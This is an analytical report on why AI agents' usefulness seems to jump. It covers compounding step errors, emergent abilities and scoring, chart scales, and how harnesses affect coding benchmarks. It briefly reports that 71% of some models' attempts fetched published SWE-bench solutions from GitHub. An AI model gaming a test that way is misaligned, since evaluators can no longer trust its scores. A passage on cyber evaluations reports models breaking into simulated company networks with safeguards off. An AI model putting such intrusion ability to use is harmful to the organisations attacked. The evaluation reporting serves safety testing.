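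An agent's usefulness grows more gradually when jobs vary in length. Suppose that some jobs have 20 steps, some 60 and some 180, and that prompting and checking always take half as long as doing the job by hand. The agent becomes worth using for the shortest jobs at an error rate of 3.4% per step, for the middle ones at 1.15% and for the longest at 0.38%. If error rates halve every seven months, the agent becomes worth using for the longest jobs almost two years after the shortest.

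Jobs differ in the context they require as well as in length. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that most emails take far less than an hour to write, yet people still write their own, largely because the model lacks information about what was said in a meeting or what the sender wants. Lower error rates on the other steps don't supply that information.

Users with similar work can also want different things from an agent. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one software engineer who has to check the agent's work every few hours, and another who hands over the longest job the agent can manage. The first gains less and less as the agent's success rate on a few hours' work approaches 100%, while the second keeps gaining as the agent becomes able to complete longer jobs.

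METR's figures can be used to check roughly whether compounding could explain the experience with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.4 or 1.6 times that of Sonnet 4.5, depending on the testing software. If the failure rate is constant, Opus 4.5 would complete 68% or 57% of the time a task that Sonnet 4.5 completed 40% of the time. In the invented example, the average time would fall from 66 minutes to 49 or 56, while doing the task by hand takes an hour. An ordinary improvement from one model to the next could therefore be enough to make delegating a task faster than doing it by hand.

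But a constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon should have grown by the same factor, and METR found that it had barely changed since GPT-5. Ord expected a more human-like k to explain the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. He was puzzled that the estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, and he suspects that the data for single models are too noisy to tell.

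### The weakest step

Economists have long studied work in which one failure spoils everything. Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 takes its name from the faulty seal involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains. In its simplest form, the value of the output is proportional to the product of the quality of every step:

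value ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When the steps of a job differ in reliability, pⁿ becomes the product of their individual success rates, so improving one step raises overall success more when the others are reliable. In a ten-step job with nine steps at 90%, raising the tenth from 90% to 100% increases overall success from 35% to 39%. With the nine at 99%, the same improvement increases it from 82% to 91%, more than twice the gain.

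*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating another. Firms may then automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the cost of checking. In their model, an AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result and has the AI start again if it is wrong. The expected human time is

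time for one attempt / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where the time for one attempt covers prompting the AI and checking the last step. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check the AI once | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and the AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a row, it succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt takes four minutes of human time, so the average total is 15.6 minutes. The firm then gives the AI the second step, even though a person would be faster at that step taken separately. An unreliable agent can already be very useful when checking its work takes so little time.

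Their second example keeps only the second and third steps and varies the AI's quality, α. The AI succeeds at the hard step with probability α¹¹ and at the easy one with probability α. Below α = 0.5, a person does both steps, which takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and the total time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, the AI does both, and the small remaining improvement in quality cuts the total to four minutes.

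At 0.92, the amount of work handed to the AI doubles at once, while the time saved starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. Karpathy's sudden switch to agents could likewise have saved him only a little time at first.

Data on which tasks people give to AI partly support the model. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to do neighbouring steps in runs, and that it is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the steps next to it. In their examples, they assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. This is often untrue of code, where a longer job usually leaves more to review, but chaining still saves time if the extra review takes less time than handling the added steps separately.

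## Are the jumps produced by the way results are scored?

Many tests of language models give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model adds two long numbers and gets one digit wrong, it scores zero, the same as for nonsense. Under this *all-or-nothing scoring*, a model that gets each of n digits right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability of roughly pⁿ, so steady improvement in p can look like a leap in the score. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the leaps in published results come from the scoring.

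### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of cases. Some were tasks that a large model could do after seeing a few examples in its prompt, such as unscrambling a word or answering questions in Persian. Others were techniques that helped only large models, including instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

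One of their graphs shows scores on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3's scores stay close to zero as training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, the compute used for the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA shows the same pattern, but its scores rise at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

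When scores stay flat as models grow, researchers can misjudge what further scaling will do. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later scored well above chance without a major change of design.

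Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about scoring. They examined six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the *loss*, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose an option, with no chain of steps to get right.

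### Marking the same answers differently

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains most of the reported cases. Their model starts from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters,

loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

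p = exp(−loss)

If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L and gets L(1 − p) tokens wrong on average. The table applies these formulas to a five-digit answer with one token per digit, for an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Chance of getting a digit right | Average digits right, out of 5 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
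|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

Among the smaller models, the share of correct digits rises with model size, but almost none of their whole answers are correct. A short test exaggerates this contrast. On 50 questions, the smallest model would score zero 98% of the time, and the next smallest 40% of the time. The smallest model would average one correct answer in about 3,000 questions.

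Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether scoring produces the jumps by having four sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by *edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure.

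"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that more than 92% of the cases of emergence other researchers had found in BIG-Bench came from two measures. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. That figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those measures, since common measures will account for many of the jumps whatever the cause. Some cases may also be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families give up to 88,000 combinations in which a sudden rise could appear.

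As a last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergence. Networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

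These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, and the arithmetic results show that it did in one of the best-known cases. They don't prove that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities.

### Thresholds that survive partial credit

Other researchers have found thresholds that remain under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss on ordinary text instead of their size. They tested three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, at regular intervals during training, and trained 28 smaller ones from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

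Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve test sets. The other four were two multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, and grade-school maths problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. For the exams, the researchers also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure has no cutoff, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2.

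Their results also cast doubt on some of the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who had made several of LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the *Brier score*. This adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On four-option questions, a model that picks an option at random and gives it all the probability has an average Brier score of 1.5. Spreading the probability evenly across the options would halve that score to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2. A smooth improvement in Brier score may therefore only show that the model has become less overconfident.

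All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't explain the flat stretch on the two exams. But the scores start to climb gradually at the threshold rather than jumping. The finding also helps explain why size thresholds move, since a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, trained on more text than GPT-3, beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

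### Luck in training

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, so they can't measure how much results vary by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models of different sizes to add numbers, with 200 models of each size. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

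At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a sudden leap or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

An average can also hide a sharp split between models. If half the copies score 100% and half score zero, the average is 50%, though no copy scores near that. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so individual models did either learn the skill or fail to in this task. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Those with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide the researchers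 made them. But success became possible at sizes well below those at which it became likely.

A similar experiment with a real language model suggests that some sudden jumps in exam scores come partly from learning the answer format, not only from gaining knowledge. Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, using 80 different seeds, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more, and above 20% all the copies were around or above chance. Random guessing earns 25%, so the copies near zero had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, a skill that instruction tuning also teaches.

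These models were small or partly reset, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times. Luck may still affect frontier models, because each one usually comes from a single very expensive run. The overall training loss varied little between seeds, so a developer watching only the loss would not notice that a model had missed a particular skill.

Some tasks also have a threshold that remains however the results are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has enough layers, and harder versions of the task require more. Scoring therefore cannot explain every threshold. It is unclear whether such limits matter for a large model, which has many layers and can often write down intermediate results instead of working them out in one pass.

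Abrupt changes can also occur while a single model is training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same point, which a quirk of one scoring rule would not cause. But users only see finished models, so if every model in a series went through such a change before release, the change cannot make one release feel much better than the last.

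### When the user marks all-or-nothing

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if the jump in scores disappears when researchers give partial credit. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the answer depends partly on what counts as mastering the task and partly on how the score is calculated.

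Edit distance shows whether a model is getting closer to the right answer, but not whether anyone can use what it writes. If the correct sum is 12,345, then 92,345 and 12,346 each have one wrong digit and the same edit distance. As a rough estimate, 12,346 is excellent and 92,345 is useless, but neither is good enough for balancing accounts.

A programmer who needs a whole program to work is also scoring results as all-or-nothing. If the share of working programs jumps from 10% to 80%, the model's underlying error rate may have fallen quite smoothly, so the jump may not reflect a sudden change in the model. The programmer still gets eight times as many working programs, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the scoring makes the model's improvement look more sudden than it was.

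This holds only when partial results are worth little. For example, a job might have 20 parts that each take five minutes to do by hand and one minute to check. If the parts are separate, like 20 product descriptions, the user keeps the good ones and rewrites the rest. The average saving is then 100p − 20 minutes, where p is the chance that the model gets a part right. If the parts form one program, and the user has to start again whenever a part is faulty because they can't find which one, the average saving is 100p²⁰ − 20 minutes.

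| Parts done right | Minutes saved, separate parts | Minutes saved, one program |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | −19 |
| 90% | 70 | −8 |
| 95% | 75 | 16 |
| 99% | 79 | 62 |

The model was already useful for the product descriptions at 80%, and further improvement adds little. For the program, improvement takes the model from wasting time to saving an hour.

Much real work falls between these extremes. A search for bugs is valuable even if it finds only half of them, and an editor can repair a translation one sentence at a time. Luu saved a lot of time with Codex even though its first answer was wrong. Good tests make programs more like product descriptions by showing which part is broken. The sharpest jumps should therefore occur in jobs where errors are hard to locate or where a single error makes the rest of the work useless.

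The way published tests are scored does not explain either of the two historical cases well. OpenAI's raters chose the better of two answers, so InstructGPT did not have to meet a fixed standard. That method can still exaggerate an improvement, because a model whose answers are always slightly better wins every comparison. Strict scoring also does not readily explain why instruction tuning made the smaller FLAN models worse, since it can hide an improvement but would not normally make one look like a decline.

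Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by less than four percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents that gives no partial credit, yet some users reported a transformation. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that all-or-nothing tests make gradual progress look sudden. If all-or-nothing scoring contributed to these users' experience, it was because partly correct work was of little use in their own jobs.

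### A network that no model could break into, and then one could

A recent security test shows how large a jump can be when results are scored all-or-nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether AI models could break into a system with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

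The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

Other tests showed a large but less all-or-nothing improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on three sets of security challenges. On one set, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On another, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, while neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Even if each challenge is pass-or-fail, a set with many levels of difficulty shows improvement more gradually than a test on a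 single network.

Compounding alone would need a big improvement to produce the result on Zero Energy. Eleven successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 76%. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol would really have succeeded one time in five and was unlucky. If the attack is a chain of equally difficult steps, going from 20% to 76% means cutting the error rate per step to about a sixth, however many steps there are:

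ln 0.20 / ln 0.76 ≈ 5.9

So GPT-6 Astra either made far fewer errors, left far fewer unrepaired, or could get past a particular obstacle that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. The strict pass mark makes the improvement look more abrupt, but it could not have turned a tiny improvement into a contrast this large.

The AI Security Institute scored attacks on an earlier simulated network, called The Last Ones, both by steps completed and by whether the whole attack succeeded. The attack has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, which is 38% more, and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. The step count gives defenders earlier warning, and it may also be closer to the real harm, since an intruder who gets only halfway can still do damage.

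### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

Scores can distort progress in ways other than all-or-nothing marking. A percentage cannot rise above 100, but the length of task an agent can complete has no fixed limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that both measures can come from the same error rate. The table uses a constant chance of error on each step.

| Error per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed with 50% probability | Powers of ten in reliability |
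|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 82% | 69 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 6,931 | 4 |

If the error rate falls tenfold every few years, three accurate charts of that progress will look different. Success on the 20-step task jumps and then levels off, the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially, and reliability measured in powers of ten rises in a straight line.

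This is why the two software engineers Fogelson and colleagues imagine would disagree about the same agent. One hands over the longest possible jobs, and the other checks every few hours. Both could have experienced the same jump when agents first became dependable, but only the first would expect another jump of the same size.

The choice between these measures also affects how long a leading company stays ahead. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers whose training budgets grow exponentially with developers whose budgets stay fixed and who improve only through better chips and methods. On any score with a ceiling, the gap may widen for years but eventually closes, because both groups approach the same limit. If progress is measured by task length, the leaders can keep increasing their lead.

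The best chess programs are still getting better at beating each other, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat a world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger one. The same applies to some dangerous abilities. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level, cheaper models may eventually pass it too, however far ahead the best models are by then.

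### Choosing the scale of a chart

Two widely used charts give very different impressions of AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, which has risen in a fairly straight line. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, curves upwards ever more steeply. Yet they rest on nearly the same formula. Epoch AI assumes that

benchmark score = σ(a · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has log h in place of C and log t in place of D. The natural counterpart of Epoch AI's index is therefore the logarithm of the time horizon, and on a logarithmic scale the horizon also looks much more like a straight line.

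Neither chart shows directly how much better one model is than another. In Epoch AI's formula, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. This is because the formula uses a logistic function. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The zero point is also arbitrary, so dividing one model's index by another's is meaningless. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, 150.

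Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one time horizon is twice as long as another. But if hours measured capability itself, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe about ability, although it may be reasonable for someone paid by the hour for the tasks. The time a person needs tends to grow very quickly as a problem gets harder for them, which stretches the upper end of the scale.

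The choice of tests can also make progress appear to speed up. METR's and Epoch AI's charts both show faster progress from 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Many of METR's shortest tasks are single actions that take seconds, while the longer ones require many actions in a row. A small improvement on each action compounds over a longer task, so a steadily improving model could appear to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Newer benchmarks on Epoch AI's index also tend to separate models more sharply than older ones. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from the tests, and the agreement between the two charts is weaker evidence than it seems.

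The choice of scale matters even when jumps are measured in months of progress. Suppose the best time horizon doubles every seven months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. On a logarithmic scale, the eight-hour model is exactly on trend. Someone who extends the previous increase of two hours would have expected six hours, and would count the other two as a jump of seven months, because the previous two-hour increase took that long. The logarithmic scale fits METR's data better, since horizons have doubled at a fairly regular pace for years while the increase in hours has kept growing.

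## How much of the jump came from the tools around the model?

Every score for a programming agent measures the model and its harness together, and a better harness can make the agent more useful even if the model stays the same. Better harnesses produced one large jump in 2024, and they may have contributed to the one users reported in late 2025.

### From a single answer to a loop

The first systems that researchers tried on SWE-bench, the larger set of problems that SWE-bench Verified comes from, used retrieval. A search program put the files that looked most relevant into the prompt, and the model wrote its whole edit in one go. These systems solved about 2% of the problems. In spring 2024, the start-up Cognition presented an agent called Devin, and researchers at Princeton University released another called SWE-agent. Both ran a model in a loop with tools, and both solved more than 12%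 of the problems they attempted.

With retrieval, the model could not ask for another file if the search program picked the wrong one. If its edit contained a misspelt name, nothing revealed the mistake before grading. In a loop, the model can look for the right file itself, run the program to see the bug, and read the error message when an edit fails. In the formula for the effective error rate, e × (1 − r), the repair rate r is zero with retrieval. A loop can raise r, so the agent can complete longer tasks even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

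Further work on elicitation brought more large gains. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy. But well before the autumn of 2025, Claude Code, Codex and several rivals already had a loop and file tools and could run tests. If tools caused another jump that autumn, it must have come from a better loop, which is a smaller change than adding one for the first time.

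### Large differences between harnesses

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team runs many models in the same harness to make their scores comparable. In that harness, called CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried the same model in Claude Code. The leaderboard's team checked the results and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that the score had risen to 78%. A further rise to 95% came from correcting errors in the grading, so 78% is the figure to compare with 42%.

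| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The best result with CORE-Agent had been 51%, from Opus 4.1. Replacing only the model lowered the score to 42%, and replacing only the harness lowered it by almost 10 percentage points. Replacing both raised it to 78%. The test has roughly 40 tasks, so each drop amounts to about four tasks and may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 27-point gain from replacing both.

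Someone who tested models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was no advance, while someone who used only Claude Code would have measured a gain of about 36 points over Opus 4.1. Programmers who switched to Opus 4.5 within Claude Code were in the same position as the second tester.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole of the same leaderboard, which covers 18 models and tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. The benchmark and the cost of the run together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the name of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that falling AI prices take about two years to bring a saving that large.

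The baseline was one general-purpose harness, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. A better baseline would have made the specialised harnesses look less impressive. Some of those harnesses may also fit their benchmark too closely to help with other work.

### A simple loop does nearly as well

METR measures time horizons mostly in two harnesses of its own, and sceptics have suggested that commercial products would do better. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple harness that takes an action, shows the model the result and repeats. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in a more complicated harness, in which some copies of the model suggest actions, others rate them, and the harness runs the highest-rated one.

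To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat the simple loop in about half of them (50.7%). Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised its allowance from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

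Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, and METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, such as saving its changes to the project's history, with nobody there to accept. The tests could therefore miss some of the products' advantages. But the usual measurements of Opus 4.5 also use METR's own harnesses, so any gain in time horizon they show did not depend on Claude Code.

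In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether switching harnesses changes results more than running the same agent again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source product OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The main test was the 45 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified. They cut off internet access because in earlier runs 71% of attempts by two families of models had fetched the published solution from GitHub.

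About 13% of the problems changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse between repeated runs with the same model and harness. The figure was also 13% between runs with different harnesses, and 26% between runs with different models. The table shows the number of problems solved in each run for four of the models.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
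| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Four of the models also attempted the easier problems, 445 of which had usable results. On average, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 did about two points better in Claude Code on these problems, but had no such lead on the hard ones.

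Scores did differ between harnesses for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the easier problems. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard ones. A company that chose a harness based on either result could end up with the wrong one for another model.

Dan, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026) estimated how much each possible source contributed to the variation in results. They ran three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks.

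| Source of variation in whether an attempt succeeded | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Remaining variation, including luck | 65.0% |

All nine combinations of model and harness solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so there was little variation to explain and neither choice seems to matter much. Comparing their shares of the variation is more informative. The choice of model accounted for about nine times as much as the choice of harness, although three different models would have given a different ratio.

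One of the three models, Inkling, did depend on its harness. It solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in a harness called Pi. Of the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

### Why the studies disagree

Luck explains some of the reported differences. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In their own first round, two harnesses differed by five problems with HY4-Preview, but in the second round all three harnesses solved 24. With 45 problems, a real difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Many published comparisons use about that many problems and run each combination of model and harness once. The gap on CORE-Bench is too large to attribute to luck.

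Sometimes a harness does badly because it is poorly connected to the test or the model. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B seem to have a similar cause. When a response exceeds the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Cut-off responses ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected problems with a higher limit, OpenCode solved them more often, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

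Small models are especially prone to such mismatches. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran four small models in five harnesses on 413 programming problems. The table shows how many problems three of the models solved in three of the harnesses.

| Model | Codex | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 61 | 63 | 102 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 30B | 14 | 89 | 79 |
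| gpt-oss 20B | 66 | 2 | 59 |

Mini-SWE-agent requires each command to be in the visible part of the model's reply, but gpt-oss sometimes produced reasoning with no visible reply. Codex's instructions told the models to edit files with a tool that wasn't on their list of available tools. After an error message, gpt-oss requested the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs, compared with 7.7% for Qwen. Scores with these agents therefore measure how well a model copes with a particular format as well as how well it programs. Nemotron beat Qwen in mini-SWE-agent but lost to it in SWE-agent.

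A harness can also become outdated. The leaderboard's team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5. If so, the jump from 42% to 78% came partly from removing those instructions. A plain loop might then have done as well as Claude Code. METR's experiment makes this plausible, although it used different tasks.

Other disagreements arise because some researchers measure accuracy and others measure how many tokens are used. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. They also cite a test in which Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens, and 52.1% in another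 with 256.9 million.

Token counts can exaggerate the difference in cost between harnesses, because harnesses count tokens differently and providers discount text that the model has recently processed. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from the companies' price lists. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. With one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short standing instructions, because it took 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and sent the growing record again at each step.

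Separating accuracy from cost removes much of the apparent conflict with Gundlach and colleagues. They compared scores at equal cost, so a wasteful harness looks worse in their analysis even if it solves just as many tasks. Users benefit from a cheaper and faster agent, but lower cost and higher speed don't explain why an agent that used to get the work wrong would start getting it right.

### Models trained inside a harness

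A model may do well in a particular harness because its developer trained it there. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could use reinforcement learning to train Claude within Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Outside developers could not easily copy the result, since they would have to train their own large model.

This kind of joint training could explain the CORE-Bench results. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from moving to Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 gained 18. Of the older models, Sonnet 4 gained 14 and Opus 4.1 lost almost 10. The leaderboard's team lists better tuning to Claude Code as one possible reason. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

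Newer models show little sign of depending so strongly on a particular harness. On the hard problems, Opus 5.5 did as well in the other two harnesses as in Claude Code. One of DeepSeek's models solved 21 of the 45 hard problems in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in others. Developers may now train their models in many harnesses, or the models may have become good enough to adapt to unfamiliar ones.

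Training in a harness can also teach a model habits that work outside it. A model trained in Claude Code to run the tests after every edit could do the same in any harness with a command line. In an experiment that swapped harnesses, the whole benefit would then appear to come from the model, even though it learned the habit in a harness. The comparisons above measure what a harness adds to the finished model and leave out what it contributed during training.

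### Weaker models need more help

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could switch on and off separately. They tested it in 176 settings, with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral. The full version had a planning aid, which asked the model to write a plan and showed it the current plan at every turn. It also had special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the success rate on SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per task.

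| Model | Full harness | Without the planning aid | Without the special tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
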